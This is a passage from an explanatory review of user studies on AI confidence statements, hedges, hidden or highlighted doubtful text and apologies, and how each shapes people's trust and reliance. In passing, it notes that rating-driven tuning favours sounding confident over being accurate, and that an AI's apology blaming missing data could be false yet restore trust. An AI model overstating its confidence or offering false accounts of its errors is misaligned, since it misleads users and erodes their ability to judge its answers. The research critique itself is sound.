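Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate with matched wording. Most participants lacked the expertise to improve on the AI's answer. When they replaced it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much unless the user has a better one, can leave the question open, or can ask somebody else.

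The method of producing a hedge can also damage the explanation. To get low-confidence wording, the researchers told the models to explain why they were not sure. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity, but its short low-confidence explanation gave a muddled reason for doubt and ended by naming a different, wrong option. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers instead had the models rewrite their original explanations in a less certain tone. The AUC was similar (0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2), so hedges can be informative without an invented reason for doubt.

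Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them identify errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence. A hedge at the start of a long, fluent explanation may therefore have less effect.

### When the stated confidence is misleading

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI-26 conference), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles.

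The researchers called the confidence calibrated if correct advice was labeled high-confidence or wrong advice was labeled low-confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose by 20% with calibrated confidence and 2% with miscalibrated confidence. These are percentage points, because the researchers subtracted the share of correct first answers from the share of correct final ones. People in a pilot solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so a gain of 20 percentage points would bring them to about 46%, while a 20% relative increase would bring them to about 31%.

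This experiment shows what happens when people take a confidence label at face value and it turns out to be right or wrong, but not what happens when they use a well-calibrated system. Everyone saw eight puzzles with calibrated advice, seven with miscalibrated advice and five with medium-confidence advice. A high or low label therefore matched whether the advice was correct only eight times out of 15, and people could not have learned to rely on it. All the advice had a label, so it is unclear whether calibrated labels are better than none. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and differences in difficulty could have affected the comparison.

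People whose first answer was wrong mostly rejected correct advice when it was labeled low-confidence and mostly accepted it when it was labeled high-confidence. The ratio of the odds of rejecting correct advice to the odds of accepting it was 5.96 for low-confidence advice and 0.53 for high-confidence advice.

After each puzzle, people rated the AI's usefulness on a four-point scale. Ratings averaged 2.48 for high confidence, 2.24 for medium and 1.87 for low. Calibration made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 for calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated advice. A company that adjusts its product to raise ratings would therefore have more reason to make it sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

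Miscalibration can also be much less extreme. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence differed among them.

| | Underconfident AI | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
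| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Understating confidence by ten percentage points did about as much harm as overstating it by ten, and it eliminated almost half the benefit of the AI's advice. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questionnaires would not have revealed the problem. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

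In a second experiment with 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on its accuracy during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration. But their trust in the AI's overall capability was lower than in the first experiment, by about one standard deviation for the overconfident AI and 0.7 for the underconfident one, and their own accuracy did not significantly improve.

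Lower trust was the wrong response to the underconfident AI, because a system that understates its confidence gives better advice than it seems to, so people should follow it more often. Participants seem to have treated the disclosure as a general sign of poor quality. Because they received the disclosure and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of the two lowered their trust.

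### Whether people check

The clerk in the lending example checks every hedged answer, but hedges prompt real users to check only some of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 34.1% of people said they had done their own internet search when the answer had a first-person hedge, compared with 23.0% when it didn't. Impersonal hedges made people spend about 23 seconds longer on a question.

A more detailed display can have the opposite effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

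People shown the diagram opened the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information. They also ran fewer web searches (24.7% compared with 34.2%). One person said there was no need to verify anything because the AI had summarised "all key information". People shown shaded words checked about as often as the group without uncertainty information but agreed with the AI more (73.0% compared with 67.4%), possibly because the unshaded words looked more certain by contrast.

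None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers without reducing their errors. The displays may not have distinguished the model's errors from its correct answers well, since the researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model was confident and wrong. They also calculated uncertainty differently for the shaded words than for the other two displays, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between displays.

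People disagree about what an AI's confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from a source. One assumed that an AI with high confidence had already double-checked its answer. Several used confidence to decide how much research to do themselves. Even a perfectly calibrated low score would mean different things to these users.

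In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and trip planning. This fits the lending example, where a check is worth more time when an error would cost more. In a later experiment with 5,151 people, however, participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator accompanied them, so a warning may add least to medical answers, even though people say that is where they most want one.

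### Marking doubtful passages or hiding them

If only part of an answer is doubtful, a system can mark that part or leave it out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared the two approaches with 148 employees of IBM, the researchers' own company. Each participant read four short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Participants then judged whether a statement about each subject was true, and could open the subject's Wikipedia page to check.

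| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful passages in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable passages in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful passages removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful passages made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the system significantly more when it removed doubtful passages or made them vague than they did in the other three versions. They also made more correct judgements than people who saw orange marks, though their advantage over people who saw unmarked text was not significant. Removing passages did not significantly lower ratings of completeness, perhaps because few participants had heard of the people in the biographies, so most couldn't tell what was missing.

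Orange marks had no measurable benefit. People with these marks had the lowest share of correct judgements, which is odd because the marks showed them exactly which facts were wrong. They also opened the Wikipedia page least often, although that difference was not significant. Some may have relied on the marks instead of checking the facts, and then misread the marks.

The comparison favours hiding because Do and Geyer used human fact-checks to decide which passages were doubtful. They hid only wrong passages and kept only correct ones, so people who trusted the edited text more were right to. In the wine experiment, by contrast, shrinking the uncertain bars raised trust without making the measurements or the model more reliable.

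A real system would have to estimate which facts are wrong. The biographies contained 34 facts on average, about 15 of them wrong. If the system hid 65% of the wrong facts and 15% of the right ones, as with the informative hedges, it would remove about ten wrong facts and three right ones. The share of wrong facts would fall from 43% to about 24%. But about five errors would remain, unmarked, in a text that readers might now trust more.

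## Are users more forgiving of errors made with low confidence?

A system that expresses doubt can lose some of its appeal even before it makes an error. It might regain some of that appeal if users are more forgiving of errors made with low confidence, so that their trust or reliance falls less than it would after a confident error. Studies of human witnesses support this idea. The AI experiment that seems to support it compared confident errors with hesitant correct answers, so it didn't isolate the effect of low confidence on how users respond to errors.

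### The betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, players saw the system's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that decision, and learned whether they had won or lost. The researchers used questions about invented facts because, when they tried real trivia, players looked up the answers.

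Normally, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, but under the usual definition, 60% of the answers with 60% confidence would be right, and here all of them were. The confidence was still informative, since players who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly.

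The control group saw only these ordinary answers. Two other groups saw ten ordinary answers, then five misleading ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. The misleading answers were wrong but had 70% to 100% confidence for one group, and were right but had 10% to 40% confidence for the other.

Players bet an average of 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw confident errors. After the fifteenth question, players earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 cents in the group that saw low-confidence correct answers, and 4.0 cents in the group that saw confident errors.

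The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. They estimated the change in bets by comparing each player's bets before and after the errors.

| Confident errors | Change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to / after question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to / after question 40 | Later earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 / 6.8 | 92% / 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 / 6.4 | 87% / 88% | 4.8 |
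| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 84% / 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 86% / 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 80% / 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 72% / 84% | 2.9 |

A single confident error may still do harm, although its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The estimated drop is about a third of the drop after five errors, and the experiments may have been too small to detect it. The data include about 18,000 bets from only about 300 players across all the groups.

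Players who saw more than five errors bet no less than those who saw five, but they earned less because they became worse at judging the answers. Their judgement later improved more than their bets did. After question 40, players who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but still bet 1.5 cents less. Betting that much less costs someone who is right 90% of the time about 1.2 cents per question. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-lasting, but the whole game took less than seven minutes on average.

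The damage also spread to other types of question. When the researchers mixed trivia with mathematics and put confident errors in only one of the two, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

### Did players forgive anything?

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude in their abstract that users are "more forgiving" of a hesitant right answer than of a confident wrong one, even though the payoff is the same. Players who go by the stated confidence lose their bet in both cases. But a hesitant right answer is not an error, so the result shows only that people punish overconfidence more than underconfidence.

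Even in that comparison, the system's accuracy differed between groups. The confident-error group saw five wrong answers in a row, while the control group would have seen 1.5 on average over the same five questions. By question 15, the system had been right about 47% of the time for the confident-error group, 70% for the control group and 80% for the group with hesitant right answers. Players may have become cautious partly because the system looked less accurate.

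The losses may not have been equal in practice either. The confident errors had an average confidence of 85%, 35 points above 50%, while the low-confidence correct answers averaged 25%, 25 points below it. Players who bet more when the confidence was further from 50% would have lost more on the confident errors.

The control group offers some indirect evidence about errors made with low confidence. These players saw about 18 wrong answers, none with more than 55% confidence, and their bets still rose during the game. This suggests that hedged errors didn't stop trust from growing, though practice alone may have raised the bets. Players could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a hedged error was usually a chance to win money. By contrast, a clerk who gets a hedged wrong answer about a lending rule still doesn't know the rule.

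### An experiment that would isolate forgiveness

A proper test needs all four combinations of confidence and correctness in the same block of five questions:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Missing from the betting game | Confident-error group |
| Low confidence | Hesitant-answer group | Missing from the betting game |

Everything before and after the block would be the same for all four groups. If $T$ is the average trust or reliance afterwards, then

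$$\text{forgiveness} = (T_{\text{high, right}} - T_{\text{high, wrong}}) - (T_{\text{low, right}} - T_{\text{low, wrong}})$$

Suppose users' later bets, which measure their trust in the system, average 7 cents after confident right answers and 5 after confident errors, but 6.5 after hesitant right answers and 6 after hesitant errors. An error then lowers the average bet by 2 cents when the system was confident and by 0.5 cents when it was hesitant. Forgiveness is the difference between these drops, 1.5 cents. This calculation separates forgiveness from the trust lost by hedging, which lowers the average bet by 0.5 cents after right answers.

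Each error should also cause every participant the same loss. Otherwise, a warning could protect trust simply by helping people reject the wrong answer and avoid the loss, which leaves them less to forgive. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, hedges placed only on an AI's wrong turns reduced acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. The proposed experiment would need about 125 people in each group to detect a forgiveness effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power.

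*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (November 2026) examines the related question of how trust depends on a robot's awareness of its own failures when it works with people. But a robot can show this awareness after failing, while stated confidence comes before the outcome.

### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how errors affect a witness's credibility. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one in which a confident witness and an unconfident one testified about a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

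Both witnesses made a mistake, so the number of errors can't explain the reversal. The reversal fits the idea that people judge whether a witness's confidence matches what the witness knows. An error casts doubt on everything else a witness was sure about if they made it confidently, but not if they were unsure.

The participants were college students judging human witnesses, so the results may not apply to AI. A person who says "I'm not certain" seems to be reporting a state of mind, but users may see the same words from a chatbot as a standard disclaimer. The unconfident witness also started out less credible, so admitting doubt helped the witness's credibility only after participants learned of the error.

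In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses and concluded that credibility depends on whether witnesses were justified in believing what they said. Suppose an assistant is 95% confident about a lending rule that the government changed an hour ago. Its answer is wrong, but its confidence may have been reasonable. If people judge AI the same way, an explanation of why the system was confident could make the error easier to forgive, but a percentage alone could not.

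Judging calibration seems to be harder than judging accuracy or confidence. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and five- and six-year-olds considered how accurate and confident a speaker was, but only adults discredited speakers whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Adults also miss miscalibration when it is less obvious, as most participants did in Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs.

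### Why might a warning help?

A warning could make an error easier to forgive by lowering the user's expectations, showing that the system can flag answers that are likely to be wrong, or shifting some of the responsibility to the user.

The second explanation doesn't require users to sympathize with the system. Suppose the clerk in the lending example knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time, but not whether its hedges are informative. They may be informative, appearing on 65% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, or random, appearing on 25% of both. The clerk initially considers the two equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the hedges are informative by the ratio in the second column.

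| What the clerk sees | Probability if informative / if random | Updated chance that the hedges are informative |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with a hedge | 0.65 / 0.25 = 2.6 | 72% |
| Wrong answer without a hedge | 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47 | 32% |
| Right answer with a hedge | 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 | 38% |
| Right answer without a hedge | 0.85 / 0.75 = 1.13 | 53% |

A hedged error improves the clerk's opinion of the assistant's self-knowledge. An unhedged error lowers that opinion the most, and a hedged right answer lowers it slightly less, the same order as in the betting game. After five unhedged errors in a row, the chance that the hedges are informative falls to 2%. In practice, the clerk would probably also be unsure how accurate the assistant is, in which case any error would lower trust somewhat, hedged or not.

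The evidence that lower expectations help is weaker. If errors damage trust because they surprise people, errors on easy tasks should do more harm than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 people in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

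Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They fell less than the value of the chance to use the tool, which would be 45, 35 or 25 cents if it kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). Participants had to write their own prompts, though, so some of the low bids may reflect doubts about their own skill.

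An experiment at the University at Buffalo suggests the opposite. Manne (2025) reports in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* that describing an AI as competent made people more forgiving of a small mistake, but not of a major one. People may treat a small error as an exception when an AI has a good reputation. Neither study included a warning about a particular answer, so both are only indirect evidence about hedges.

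*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. When a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who was at fault, participants held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the team. The studies did not test warnings, but a warning might strengthen this effect, because a clerk who approved a loan after reading "I'm not sure" had a reason to check. Clerks who blame themselves might keep trusting the system and still be unhappy with it.

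Two changes to the four-group experiment could help distinguish these explanations. Randomly placed hedges would lower expectations just as much, but users would stop seeing them as self-knowledge once they learned that the hedges meant nothing. Forcing users to follow every answer would remove most of their responsibility without affecting the other two explanations.

### Apologies after the error

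Unlike a warning, an apology comes too late to prevent the error, and the system can apologize only if it or the user detects the mistake. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research from 2020 to 2023, describes three functions of an apology: to support the person harmed, to restore the offender's standing and to provide information. An apology can also accept responsibility, promise improvement or offer a remedy, whereas a warning mainly provides information.

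*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) tested a small humanoid robot that answered ten easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and deliberately gave some wrong answers. The robot apologised after each error, and 84% of participants said that this increased their trust. But no group saw errors without apologies, so it is unclear how much the apologies helped. The study had 94 participants, yet the detailed percentages, such as 32.3%, 48.4% and 83.9%, are all multiples of 1/31, so they may come from only 31 people.

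*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) did include such a control. Participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant that made mistakes. They trusted the assistant significantly more when it told them about its mistakes than when it did nothing to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better.

The wording of an apology also affects how people receive it. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a reference or gave career advice based on gender stereotypes. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, from three types: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the error, and one that acknowledged its effect on the user.

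Participants preferred the explanatory apology for the wrong booking time and the empathic apology for the biased advice. They had no clear preference for the invented reference. Of the reasons they gave for rejecting an explanatory apology, 12% were that it made excuses or shifted the blame. In every conversation, the chatbot also corrected the error and the fictional user thanked it, so the results show which apologies people like but don't show which ones restore trust.

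People can also forgive an error but stop using the system. One participant would not have been angry about the invented reference but would probably have stopped using the chatbot, "because I would expect it to make a mistake again". An experiment with 261 people, reported by TU Dortmund, similarly found that trust and use can differ. After a chatbot failed, explanations and human-like responses restored stated trust about equally well, but more people kept using the chatbot after an explanation.

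### Is an AI harder to forgive than a person?

A study of apologies by AI and human experts suggests that users are more forgiving of errors made with low confidence. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consulting company's summary of the study, describes two experiments in which people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with an adviser's help. The adviser gave good estimates, made a large error and then, in most conditions, apologised.

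The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 75 has a weight of 0.5. After the error and apology, this weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert, but people's stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI.

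A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. When people estimated weights, blaming the data (saying that the AI's information had not included similar images) helped more than blaming the tool's own limitations. This seems to conflict with *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study in which 37 people thought better of agents that accepted the blame than of those that blamed others.

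The kind of agent may explain some of the conflict. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested both kinds of apology in an investment game with 193 people. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents regained more when they blamed circumstances.

The apology that blames the data is close to a description of epistemic uncertainty. If a system can detect after an error that its training data included few similar images, it could often have warned the user beforehand, when the user could still have ignored the advice. An effective apology could also be false. For example, a bank might regain its clerks' trust by blaming missing data for a fault in the model.

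A promise to improve can backfire too. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* summarises earlier research in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it had said nothing. Even without a promise, repeated failure can make people less willing to give a robot another chance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised for its errors on construction-style tasks, and 90% of participants were willing to let it try again after one failure, but only 63% were after two.

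### When the error happens and how serious it is

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 364 people. Participants played a military operator or a social media moderator and watched an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, the AI made one error, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The error was mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. The remaining groups saw no errors. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

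Trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. Timing also had a significant effect, even without the groups that saw no errors (p = 0.047), although average trust was similar whether the error came first (3.11) or last (3.01). Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild error in the same place. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

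A late error is fresh in people's minds when they rate the AI, and no correct classifications follow to offset it. The ratings might have partly recovered if the AI had gone on to classify more images correctly. The interaction between timing and severity is also uncertain, because it was significant in the full analysis (p = 0.005) but not when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors (p = 0.08).

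Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving in the military role. A severe final error significantly lowered trust there, by 0.85 points, while none of the social media comparisons were significant. But the corresponding drop in the social media role was 0.55 points, and with only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The overall analysis also found no significant effect of context.

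The AI in this experiment never stated its confidence, so the results don't show whether a warning would have made users more forgiving. It would be most useful to test this with severe errors, because a warning might help only after small mistakes, as a reputation for competence did in the Buffalo experiment. After a serious loss, a user may care little that the system had said it wasn't sure.
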